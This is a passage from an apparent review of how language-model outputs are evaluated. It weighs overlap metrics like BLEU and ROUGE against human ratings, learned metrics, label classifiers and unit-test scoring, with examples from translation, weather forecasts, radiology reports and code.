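| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.7% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.2% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 32.5% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 46.3% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Among the eight models that Wu and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, GPT-5 gave the most accurate ratings, but its comments were the least similar to the experts'. Llama 3.3-70B gave the least accurate ratings and the most similar comments. No model was good at the ratings, since guessing would give about 33%, so the ranking rests on fairly small differences. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini raised its rating accuracy by 13 points and also increased its overlap scores with the experts' comments.

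The codes are also an outcome measure that doesn't depend on wording, but they rank the models differently from the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best at codes, and GPT-5 was second from last among the prompted models. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.21. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini raised its accuracy on ratings but made its codes slightly worse.

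## The view that overlap scores are a usable proxy for quality

The case for overlap scores starts with the fact that the alternatives are slow and expensive. *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) gives figures for trials of programs that turn data into text. One team tested computer-written letters meant to help people stop smoking by sending letters to 2,000 smokers and counting how many quit. The trial took 20 months and cost £75,000. More typical trials took six months and cost about £20,000, and most depended on the goodwill of busy doctors and other experts.

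Human evaluation is still slow. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 business questions. An expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a single question. A laptop can compute BLEU for a whole test set in seconds, and once someone has written the references, testers can score any number of models against them.

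Overlap scores are also repeatable, since two teams that run the same BLEU program on the same outputs get the same number. Human ratings can vary with the rater. In one of Reiter and Belz's experiments, one expert's ratings averaged 4.17 out of 5, while the experts as a group averaged 3.06. That expert happened to rate four texts from one text-generation program and only one from its main rival, which may have inflated the first program's average.

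Early tests suggested that overlap scores were related to quality. The paper that introduced BLEU compared BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English translation systems with human ratings and found that the two correlated. Later studies of translation confirmed this many times. At the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition, correlations between reference-based metrics and human ratings were generally above 0.8.

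Most of these studies use Pearson's r. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it depends on the sizes of the scores and not only on their order. If x is each system's overlap score and y its average human rating,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the systems. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

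Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine. Doctors may judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood rather than by how long patients live, but only because validation studies have linked the two. Overlap scores need the same kind of evidence, gathered under conditions like those in which people use the scores.

### Wind forecasts for oil rigs

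Reiter and Belz tested the scores in a very narrow domain, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. These texts have a tiny vocabulary and almost no grammar ("SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE"), so one might expect word-overlap scores to work well on them.

In the first experiment, five programs wrote texts from the same wind information, which came from forecasts written by professionals. Nine experts, who had experience reading such forecasts, and 21 non-experts gave each text a single score from 0 to 5. Three meteorologists supplied the references by rewriting the professionals' texts. Across the five programs, BLEU-4 correlated at 0.70 with the experts' ratings and 0.80 with the non-experts'. When Reiter and Belz added the professionals' own forecasts as a sixth system, the correlation with the experts' ratings fell to 0.46. The references were edited copies of those forecasts, so the forecasts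 got a BLEU-4 of 0.95, but the experts ranked them third.

The second experiment added two programs that also selected which changes in the wind to mention. Fourteen new expert readers saw the raw weather data and rated each text for clarity and accuracy on a seven-point scale. This time the meteorologists wrote their references from the raw data.

| | Clarity | Accuracy | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
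| SumTime (hand-written rules) | 5.04 | 5.07 | 0.187 | 0.155 |
| Statistical program, likeliest choices | 4.79 | 4.32 | 0.244 | 0.180 |
| SumTime wording, professionals' content | 4.61 | 3.96 | 0.281 | 0.227 |
| Statistical program, weighted random choices | 4.54 | 3.89 | 0.221 | 0.169 |
| Professional forecasters | 4.50 | 4.11 | 0.227 | 0.210 |
| Template (a forecaster's flowchart) | 4.04 | 4.46 | 0.106 | 0.089 |
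| Statistical program, purely random choices | 3.64 | 3.79 | 0.162 | 0.156 |

BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.58 with clarity and −0.28 with accuracy. The other four metrics in the study, including two versions of ROUGE, also correlated negatively with accuracy. Kendall's tau for BLEU-4, calculated from the same table, is 0.33 with clarity and −0.05 with accuracy, so BLEU-4's ranking is close to random with respect to accuracy.

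Readers rated SumTime highest on both counts, but it came fifth on BLEU-4 and sixth on ROUGE-2, just below the program that picked its wording rules at random. The template came second on accuracy but last on every metric. Its forecasts reported the wind correctly but described it clumsily, with phrases like "becoming 08-13 in the mid-afternoon" where a meteorologist would write that the wind was easing or decreasing.

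The scores did much better when every text had the same content. BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.86 with clarity across the five kinds of text that used the professionals' wind information. Overlap with a forecaster's text seems to measure whether a text reads like a forecaster's, which is useful when the facts are already settled.

This evidence comes from seven systems at most. Reiter and Belz say that none of their correlations would pass a strict significance test, though they believe the pattern is real. An earlier study of computer-generated paraphrases by Stent, Marge and Singhai (2005) found roughly the opposite, that metrics tracked accuracy but not fluency. Reiter and Belz suspect this happened because the only reference was the sentence being paraphrased. Scoring against the original sentence favors programs that change it as little as possible, and a barely changed sentence is usually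 still accurate.

Readers of the forecasts cared more about accuracy than ease of reading. In an earlier SumTime trial, some people found one forecast easier to read and the other more accurate. They judged the more accurate one better overall in 55% of these cases and the easier-to-read one better in 18%.

### What 284 correlations add up to

Evidence from one small domain is not enough to answer the question. Reiter's 2018 review searched the main archive of language-technology papers for every study that compared BLEU with human evaluations of at least five systems or texts, and found 284 correlations in 34 papers. Reiter classified a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low or negative. He adapted these thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. The institute gives weight to a surrogate endpoint only if its correlation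 with the real outcome is at least medium.

Correlations were mostly medium or high only for comparisons of whole translation systems by their average scores. They were poor for single translations, and for programs that generate text from data, both for whole systems and for single texts. Of the six correlations from other kinds of language system, five were low.

Even in the good category, correlations varied widely from year to year. Ten WMT competitions from 2007 to 2016 tested BLEU on the same two tasks, translating news from German to English and from English to German. The German-to-English correlations ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013, and the English-to-German ones from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013. Only 6 of the 20 reached 0.70. Part of the spread comes from the organisers' switch from a rank correlation to Pearson's r in 2014. But a developer with a new task cannot know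 in advance whether the correlation will be high or low.

Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for diagnosis while developing translation systems, which is what its inventors proposed it for. The evidence doesn't support using it on other kinds of text, on individual texts, or as a paper's main evidence that one method is better than another. Most evaluations of fine-tuned models on narrow tasks fall into at least one of these three categories. None of the 34 papers he reviewed measured effects on real users, and the one paper that compared systems' BLEU scores with task success found only low or negative correlations.

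### How one unusual system can set the correlation

Part of the spread comes from which systems are compared. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, examines the 2005 round of an annual US evaluation, in which the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were fully automatic systems of one type that had learned from the same parallel texts, and most of their builders had tuned them to raise BLEU.

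Callison-Burch and colleagues measured the fit with R², the square of Pearson's r. For ratings of how much of the meaning each translation kept, R² was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the edited one. For fluency ratings, it rose from 0.002 to 0.74.

The edited translations lost points for their wording. For example, one reference said that an Iranian minister "would boycott" a conference, and the edited version said "will not attend", which keeps the meaning but doesn't match. BLEU also gives some bad text as much credit as good text, because it doesn't check the order of matching pieces. Output A from the first section would keep its BLEU-4 of 0.52 if it read "Evidence of pneumonia the chest X-ray shows", since both halves still match. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculate that an 18-word translation with 10 matching bigrams has at least 40,320 orderings that would score about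 the same.

In a second test, they compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems that learned from data. They trained the weaker statistical system on 1/64 of the available text so that its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested.

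An unusual system can also raise a correlation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 WMT results. For English to German, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings over 22 systems, almost as high as the best newer metrics. Two systems were much worse than the rest, and without them the correlation fell to 0.81 and the gap to the newer metrics widened. For English to Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

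The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Take five systems of similar quality and one very bad one:

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 31 |
| 2 | 76 | 33 |
| 3 | 74 | 30 |
| 4 | 72 | 33 |
| 5 | 70 | 31 |
| 6 | 40 | 12 |

Over the first five systems, r is 0, so BLEU gives no help in choosing among them. With system 6 included, r is 0.97. That system is bad and lies so far from the others that the fitted line effectively connects just two points, the cluster and the outlier. Kendall's tau-b rises only from 0 to 0.36. The same thing happens when a paper adds an old or tiny model as a baseline. The metric will almost always rank that model last, as any reader would, and the correlation then looks strong.

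Mathur and colleagues propose dropping systems whose human ratings are too far from the median, which here is 73. They take the median of the systems' distances from that rating and multiply it by 1.483, which gives about 4.4. They then drop any system that is more than 2.5 times that amount from the median rating. System 6 is 7.4 times that amount away, and none of the others is more than 1.1 times. The check deliberately uses only the human ratings, because a system with a normal human rating and a strange BLEU score, like the edited Arabic entry, may be evidence that the metric is wrong, and dropping it would hide the error.

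### Choosing between two versions

Developers usually need to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and seldom have to rank 22 systems. Mathur and colleagues compared human ratings with metric scores for 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 competition. Most published papers reported BLEU gains of 1 to 2 points on the 100-point scale, and gains of that size matched an improvement in human ratings only about half the time. When BLEU differed by 3 to 5 points, people saw no reliable difference in about a quarter of the pairs. When BLEU showed no significant difference, people judged one system better in half of the pairs.

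The largest test of this kind is *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), from a team at Microsoft. It used 2.3 million ratings of individual sentences translated by 4,380 systems. The raters were paid bilingual speakers who saw the source sentence but no reference, so a reference's wording couldn't influence them. For each of 3,344 pairs of systems, the team checked whether the metric and the raters ranked the same system higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

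They tested two families of metric. BLEU and ChrF compare strings, BLEU by matching sequences of words and ChrF by matching sequences of characters. The second family, which includes BERTScore (described in the first section) and the learned metrics BLEURT and COMET, relies on pretrained language models. Developers trained BLEURT and COMET further on human ratings of translations. One version of COMET needs no reference translation.

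| | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a clear human preference | 78 such pairs from parliamentary debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 61.5% |
| ChrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 57.7% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% | 89.7% |
| COMET, no reference | 83.2% | 95.3% | 93.6% |
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 93.6% |

BLEU agreed with the raters on 94.6% of the 1,176 pairs where they were surest, so it is rarely wrong about large differences. It does worst on close decisions, where developers most need help. In 203 pairs, the raters clearly preferred one system but BLEU was higher for the other, typically by 1.3 points. A significance test on the BLEU scores helps. When Kocmi and colleagues counted only pairs in which BLEU differed significantly, it matched the raters 83.4% of the time. But the raters had a clear preference in 27.4% of the pairs that the test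 treated as ties.

Kocmi and colleagues recommend COMET as the main metric and ChrF as a second one, and they write, "Do not use BLEU."

Kocmi and colleagues also found signs that relying on BLEU had distorted their own product. Their team sent a new version of a model to human raters only if its BLEU score had gone up. On 161 comparisons between successive internal models, BLEU agreed with the raters 99.4% of the time, the best result of any metric. On 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, which had not been screened by BLEU, it agreed 90.7% of the time, while COMET stayed at about 98% on both sets. The screening had probably removed cases in which BLEU would have been wrong, including better models that the raters never saw. Kocmi and colleagues call this evidence indirect because they didn't rate the rejected models, and the remaining pairs may simply have been easy to tell apart.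 Any team that picks fine-tuned models by ROUGE and then checks only the winner by hand also risks rejecting better models.

### Learned metrics outside their training domain

Learned metrics clearly did better than string matching in the Microsoft data. A hospital or law firm needs to know whether that advantage holds in a domain that the metric's developers never trained on. BLEURT and COMET had learned mainly from ratings of translated news, so Kocmi and colleagues looked separately at transcripts of parliamentary debates (the last column of the table), where the learned metrics were further ahead than elsewhere. They also stayed ahead on news in languages for which the developers had no ratings. In those languages, COMET matched the raters in 97.3% of clear cases, BLEURT in 94.6% and BLEU in 89.9%.

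This is good evidence about new subject matter and new languages. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because a debate transcript still has a source sentence and a translation of it, and 78 pairs is a small sample. Judging whether a corrected clinical note names the right drug is further from what these metrics were trained on. MEDEC's correction score, which is partly BLEURT, ranked the nine models in exactly the same order as ROUGE-1 alone. ROUGE-1 also makes up a third of that score, so this doesn't prove that BLEURT failed, but including BLEURT didn't improve the rank of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose corrections were wordy.

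Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that a learned metric may carry over biases from its training data, fail in a particular domain, or reward fluent text over accurate text. It is also hard to find out why a learned metric gave a low score, whereas with BLEU anyone can look up which words didn't match. For these reasons, they keep a string-based metric as a secondary check. Their comparison dates from 2021 and covers only translation, so a team that wants to use a learned metric on another task should first test it against a few hundred human ratings of its own.

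### What the reference rewards

Overlap scores can misjudge quality partly because of the references. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, changed the references but not BLEU itself. Human translators tend to follow the source sentence phrase by phrase, which gives translations a recognisable style that linguists call translationese. A machine that does the same will share more n-grams with the reference than one that writes more natural German.

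Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase the official 2019 English-to-German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. With the paraphrases as references, BLEU's Kendall's tau with the human ranking of all 22 systems rose from 0.72 to 0.79. The difference is much larger among the best systems:

| System | Human rating | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
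|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft, first entry | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft, second entry | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

The system that humans rated highest ranked sixth of seven by BLEU with the official reference. Across the seven systems, tau-b between BLEU and the human ratings is 0.20 with the official reference and 0.95 with the paraphrased one. Absolute scores fell by two thirds with the paraphrased reference, so a BLEU of 15 does not by itself indicate poor quality.

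The matching n-grams explain the improvement. With the official reference, the four-token sequence that the Facebook system matched most often was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, at 28 matches. With the paraphrased reference, the most common matches were phrases like "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". The paraphrasers had changed the stock phrases, so the remaining matches were mostly names and facts.

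In a smaller test, Freitag and colleagues compared a plain translation system with two modified to write more natural German. Human raters preferred both modified systems, scoring them 86.1 and 87.8 out of 100 against 84.5 for the plain one. BLEU with the official reference gave the plain system the highest score, 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked all three in the same order as the raters.

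Using several references at once gave no better correlation than using a single paraphrased one. More accurate references didn't guarantee a better ranking either, since raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy (81.8) than the official translations (85.3). In a narrow domain, where one department may have written every reference, its habits of phrasing are likely to matter at least as much as translationese does here.

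### Scores on answers from language models

Most of this evidence comes from systems much weaker than today's language models, and from texts a sentence or two long. Work from 2026 covers open-ended answers, where one reference can't include everything a good answer might contain.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) took questions from r/AskReddit, a forum where people ask each other for opinions and stories, and used the replies as references. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 questions in under 50 words each. The scoring program compared each answer with every direct reply to its question (a median of 14 replies) and kept the best match. For a baseline, the researchers paired each question with a model's answer to a different question.

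| | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five models | 21.1 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Highest of the five models | 22.6 | 25.1 | 21.8 |
| Answers to the wrong question (average) | 16.6 | 15.2 | 12.3 |

Every model beat the baseline on every overlap score, so the scores detect whether an answer belongs to its question. But an answer to the wrong question still gets about three quarters of the BLEU-1 score of a real one, from ordinary English words alone. The differences between models are small. Krishnappa and colleagues measure them with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores. The largest difference between any two models is 0.14 for BLEU-1, which is negligible, and 0.40 for ROUGE-L.

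Answer length probably explains much of what separation there is between the models. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12 words per answer and Falcon3-10B averaged 15, while the other three wrote 27 to 33. Qwen and Falcon took the top two places on all five overlap scores in the study. BERTScore's precision separated the models best at first, with a d of up to 0.63, but this fell to 0.09 once Krishnappa and colleagues controlled for length.

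They blame the metrics because no metric they tried worked both for recognising real answers and for ranking the models. But the five models may be about equally good at answering Reddit questions, which would leave little to rank. Scores from three model judges also separated the models only weakly, and no humans ranked them, so the study doesn't settle which explanation is right. It does show that a gap of one or two points between models on a task like this means very little.

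In the *EuroExec* study, human experts found large differences between the models. Two experts graded each answer against a general rubric and a question-specific checklist, then ranked the answers by preference. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, while Mistral Large, in last place, solved 18.4%. Arnal and colleagues conclude that automatic measures fall short on such tasks and that human evaluation remains the best method.

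Their data also suggest that a metric can't reasonably be expected to match an expert on single answers much better than another expert does. When two experts ranked the answers to the same question, Kendall's tau between their rankings was only about 0.34, and it was 0.43 for rankings derived from the checklists. Yet the experts' average scores over 413 questions clearly separated each model from the next, and Arnal and colleagues estimate that about 100 questions would have been enough.

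Averaging over many questions tends to cancel out one expert's quirks, but often not the errors of an overlap score. If long answers lose points on every question, a bigger test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. The long answers of the 70B model with retrieval in the electrocardiography study are an example. A metric can therefore have a respectable item-level correlation and still rank models badly if their answers differ in length or style.

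### Where overlap scores are still useful

The evidence supports a few uses of overlap scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues support using BLEU to track broad changes to a single system and to compare systems built in similar ways. In fine-tuning, that covers successive checkpoints of the same model, tested with the same prompt and length limit. It doesn't cover comparing a fine-tuned model with a commercial one that writes in its own style, which is closer to comparing Systran with a statistical system. Callison-Burch and colleagues also accept tuning a translation system's settings to raise BLEU until a better metric is available, but Reiter and Belz advise against such tuning for programs that generate text from data.

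Overlap scores are also good at catching breakdowns. If a training run goes wrong and the model starts repeating itself or answering in the wrong language, a test will show a sharp drop in BLEU within minutes, without anyone reading the outputs. The random baseline from *RECOM* makes this check more informative and takes little extra work. The evaluator scores each output against another patient's reference and sees how much lower the result is. In a narrow domain the difference may be small. If 90 of 100 X-ray reports are normal and share the same stock sentence, a model that writes that sentence every time will score high on both the real and the shuffled references.

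Overlap scores are most reliable as a proxy for quality when the content is fixed and only the wording can vary, as in the oil-rig forecasts that all described the same wind. A hospital that already has the findings as structured data and wants a model to write them up in the house style is in a similar position, though it would still need a separate check that the sentences match the data.

Kocmi and colleagues recommend that teams publish their models' outputs on public test sets along with the scores, whatever metric they choose. Other people can then recalculate the results with a better metric or read the texts.

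## The view that the task outcome should be scored directly

An overlap score rewards an output for resembling one acceptable answer. Supporters of outcome scoring argue that the output should be judged by whether it serves its purpose. A one-line X-ray summary should tell a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia, and a program should do its job when it runs. Testers who can check that directly don't need to compare wording.

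The objection is clearest for code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argues that matching against a reference can't account for the many different programs that do the same job. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with the two X-ray sentences in the first section, where output B was right about the patient but got a BLEU of 0.

Testers check the outcome differently depending on whether the model produces a bare label, free text that contains labels, or something a computer can run or parse.

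### Scoring the label itself

When the output is only a label, task accuracy already measures the outcome, and style has no effect as long as the scoring program correctly extracts the label from the reply. But a model can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

One cause is an uneven test set combined with a lenient scoring formula. In MedRECT's Japanese set, 367 of the 663 notes contain errors, so a program that flags every note has a precision of 0.554, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.71. Eight of the 17 model configurations that Iwase and colleagues tested score below this baseline, including GPT-4.1 (0.658) and all three models built for medicine. On the English notes, three configurations score below the equivalent baseline.

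Those eight aren't necessarily worse than the program that flags everything. F1 doesn't count the sound notes that a model correctly leaves alone, so the program's 296 false alarms lower its score only a little. A careful model that caught half the errors and never raised a false alarm would get an F1 of 0.667, also below the baseline, though a hospital would prefer it. Averaging the success rates on faulty notes and on sound notes avoids the problem. A program that gives every note the same answer then gets 50%, and the careful model gets 75%.

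Multiple choice has a different weakness, because the model only has to recognise the right answer. A model that rules out two of four options on every question and guesses between the rest scores 50% on average without knowing any of the answers. Iwase and colleagues chose error correction partly because they think multiple-choice scores represent real clinical reasoning poorly. The electrocardiography study gives this view some support, because the model that led on multiple choice ranked behind three others on the cardiologist's open questions.

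An exam key can also be narrower than good practice. In one MedRECT item, built from a Japanese licensing question, an 80-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer tells a visiting doctor that she wants to end it all. The key is the best first reply, in which the doctor acknowledges her distress and asks to hear more. GPT-5's correction had the doctor assess her suicide risk and make sure she was safe. Iwase and colleagues point out that an answer with such added steps may be clinically defensible but score lower for similarity to the key.

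A correct label can also come with a wrong explanation. On MedRECT's English set, DeepSeek-V3 got a detection F1 of 0.684. Even with perfect precision, that score requires the model to have flagged at least 52% of the faulty notes, but it identified the faulty sentence in only 42.0% of them. So in at least 19% of the faulty notes it flagged, it picked the wrong sentence. The real share is probably higher, since its precision was surely below 1. The problem is worse for weak models when there are only two possible labels. The tuned Llama model in the Indian court study did little better than guessing, so a correct verdict from it is little reason to trust its explanation.

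### Extracting labels from free text

Most narrow-domain models write sentences, and a tester who wants labels has to extract them. Radiology researchers have done this for years. A common tool is CheXbert, a classifier based on the language model BERT, which labels 14 predefined categories of finding in chest X-ray reports. The tester runs it on the radiologist's report and the model's, then calculates F1 from the two sets of labels. Suppose the radiologist mentions fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and the model mentions the fluid and pneumonia. One of the model's two labels is right, and the model found one of the radiologist's two, so F1 is 0.5 regardless of wording. However, the labels don't record side or amount, so a small amount of fluid on the left and a large amount on the right get the same label.

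*Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Boag, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), an early test of this approach, compared neural networks with deliberately crude methods of writing reports. One crude method picked random sentences from real clinical reports, and another generated text from n-gram statistics. The random sentences scored higher on BLEU and on CIDEr, an overlap score from image captioning, but the n-gram text was more clinically accurate. The more sophisticated models did best on both kinds of score, so the disagreement was among the weaker methods.

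Among better models, the disagreement can appear throughout the table. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored six published models on the same chest X-ray test set with many metrics. The table shows three of these metrics, all out of 100. GREEN is a model judge that lists a report's errors against the reference and converts them into a score.

| Model | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | BLEU | GREEN |
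|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 55.1 | 4.9 | 29.6 |
| Libra, 7B | 53.7 | 4.6 | 28.0 |
| Libra, 3B | 52.5 | 5.1 | 29.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.7 | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| CheXpert-Plus | 47.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Med-CXRGen-F | 45.2 | 5.9 | 28.1 |

Kendall's tau between CheXbert F1 and BLEU is −0.47, and the two models with the highest BLEU have the lowest CheXbert F1. Someone who favours outcome scoring would trust CheXbert F1 here, but GREEN's ranking agrees better with BLEU (tau 0.47) than with CheXbert F1 (0.07).

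Xu and colleagues also compared metrics with radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors in 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 X-ray studies. GREEN agreed best with the counts, but only weakly. Across all 624 reports, tau-b between a higher GREEN score and fewer errors was 0.18. It was indistinguishable from 0 for BLEU and ROUGE and −0.07 for CheXbert, so reports with better CheXbert label scores tended to have slightly more of these errors.

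Comparing only the three reports on the same X-ray is closer to what a developer needs, and it changes the results. GREEN was still first, at 0.20, but BERTScore (0.16) and BLEU (0.15) came next, ahead of CheXbert. The comparison is rough because BLEU's figure comes from 89 studies and GREEN's from 159.

CheXbert was much better at tracking findings that a report left out, with a tau-b of 0.50, twice GREEN's. SRR-BERT, a similar classifier with 55 labels, reached 0.51. No metric reliably tracked findings that a report had made up. Report length may explain both results. A report that mentions more conditions misses fewer of them and so matches more labels, but it also has more chances to get a location or severity wrong or to invent something.

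Later radiology metrics therefore tend to count and weigh individual errors. *CRIMSON* (2026) compared a model-based metric with the error counts of six radiologists on 50 cases, and weighting errors by severity gave the highest correlations. For a new benchmark of body scans, *RadMatch* (2026) had radiologists log each error separately and mark whether it would change treatment or follow-up.

Specialists' judgments are an uncertain target for such metrics because specialists disagree with each other. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists independently marked omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports, half written by radiologists and half by models. Tau-b between the two readers was 0.39, and the metric under test, which works without a reference report, reached 0.30. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also warns that a high correlation with radiologists' error counts isn't enough to show that a metric is clinically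 reliable.

### Classifiers for a task that people do badly

Classifiers can also help when human readers can't judge the outcome reliably. De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction of automatic evaluation and task framing in headline style transfer*, studied programs that rewrite headlines from the left-wing Italian newspaper *la Repubblica* in the style of the right-wing *Il Giornale*, and the reverse. In earlier work, three people tried to tell which paper real headlines came from. They were right 57% to 62% of the time and rarely agreed with each other.

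De Mattei and colleagues instead trained three classifiers to predict which newspaper a headline sounds like, whether the new headline is about the same story as the original, and whether it fits the article. A rewrite succeeds only if it passes all three checks. They compared a summariser, which writes a new headline from the article, with three versions of a translator, which was trained on pairs of headlines about similar stories. The table averages the two directions.

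| System | Same story | Fits article | New style | Passes all three | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 64.4% | 87.4% | 61.6% | 34.5% | 0.023 | 0.151 |
| Translator, loosely matched pairs | 53.8% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 37.9% | 0.012 | 0.133 |
| Translator, closely matched pairs | 74.4% | 84.6% | 74.7% | 47.0% | 0.013 | 0.148 |
| Translator, both kinds of pairs | 73.6% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 49.6% | 0.017 | 0.155 |

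The summariser came first on BLEU and last on the combined check. According to the classifiers, it came last because its headlines often failed to change style, though they usually fitted the article. All the BLEU scores are so close to 0 that their order means little, and ROUGE agreed somewhat better with the classifiers.

It is harder to show that the classifiers' ranking is correct, because there are no reliable human ratings to compare it with. The evidence is the classifiers' F1 scores on real headlines, which were about 0.80 for style and at least 0.96 for the two content checks. The style classifier was trained partly on the same headlines as the systems it scored, so it may give higher scores to systems that reproduce quirks of that collection.

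### When the classifier is wrong

An extracted label can be wrong because the model made a mistake or because the classifier did. De Mattei and colleagues measured classifier error by running real headlines from the target newspaper through their three checks. Only 74.3% passed in one direction and 78.1% in the other. These rates are almost exactly the product of the three classifiers' hit rates (0.78 × 0.95 × 0.99 is 0.73, and 0.83 × 0.95 × 0.99 is 0.78). A perfect system could not be expected to score much higher, so the best translator's 49.6% is a stronger result than it would be if 100% were achievable.

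Random classifier errors shrink the differences between models. If a classifier recognises 80% of the successes and wrongly accepts 20% of the failures, then

$$\text{observed rate} = 0.2 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times \text{true rate}$$

and two models with true success rates of 60% and 80% appear to have 56% and 68%. The order survives, but a test needs more items to detect the gap.

If a classifier's errors depend on a model's wording, they can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a classifier sorts X-ray summaries into "pneumonia present" and "pneumonia absent". Model 1 is right about 90% of patients but writes in an unfamiliar style, and the classifier misclassifies 10% of its summaries. Model 2 is right about 88% and writes like the classifier's training reports, so the classifier misclassifies only 2%. Model 1's measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 82%. Model 2's is 0.88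 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.02, or about 86%. A model fine-tuned on the hospital's reports could easily gain this advantage, and its change in style would look like a gain in accuracy.

Some teams check the classifier's accuracy. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the researchers found that the performance of the labelling tool CheXbert varied on their own X-ray collection. They built a second labelling tool on the DeepSeek language model and scored their fine-tuned model with both. A simpler check is to have a person label a hundred or so outputs from each model and compare the classifier's error rates across the models.

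### Running the output

A computer can check the outcome of a coding task directly. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 Python problems in HumanEval by hand because the public code that models train on already contains solutions to many existing problems. Each problem has a description of a function, a reference solution and unit tests, 7.7 on average, which check that the function produces the right result for a given input. The model writes the function, and a program runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops harmful code from doing damage. The function counts as correct only if it passes every test.

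The score is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the 200 all fail. If 20 of the 200 attempts pass, the problem scores 0.10 for pass@1 and 0.66 for pass@10 before averaging across problems.

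A short example shows why BLEU can't replace the tests. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list `l`. Suppose the reference is the first line below:

```
return [i + 1 for i in l]              reference
return [i - 1 for i in l]              fails the tests
return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))   passes the tests
```

If each word, number and symbol is a token, the line that subtracts 1 differs from the reference in one of ten tokens and has a BLEU-4 of 0.66. The last line is correct but has a BLEU-4 of 0 because it shares no three-token sequence with the reference.

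Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real outputs. They calculated BLEU for all the HumanEval programs written by their 12-billion-parameter Codex model. Within a problem, the scores of working and failing programs overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher. They concluded that a rise in BLEU may not mean that more programs work. This evidence concerns single programs from one model, so it doesn't show how often average BLEU would rank models in the wrong order. Later researchers have judged code metrics against test results. *CodeBERTScore* (2023), for example, did so with HumanEval problems in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript.

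Codex is itself a fine-tuned model, and the tests show what the tuning achieved. With one attempt per problem, a general GPT model of the same size solved none. After training on public code, Codex solved 28.8%, and further training on correct standalone functions raised this to 37.7%. These results are from 2021, and current models do far better.

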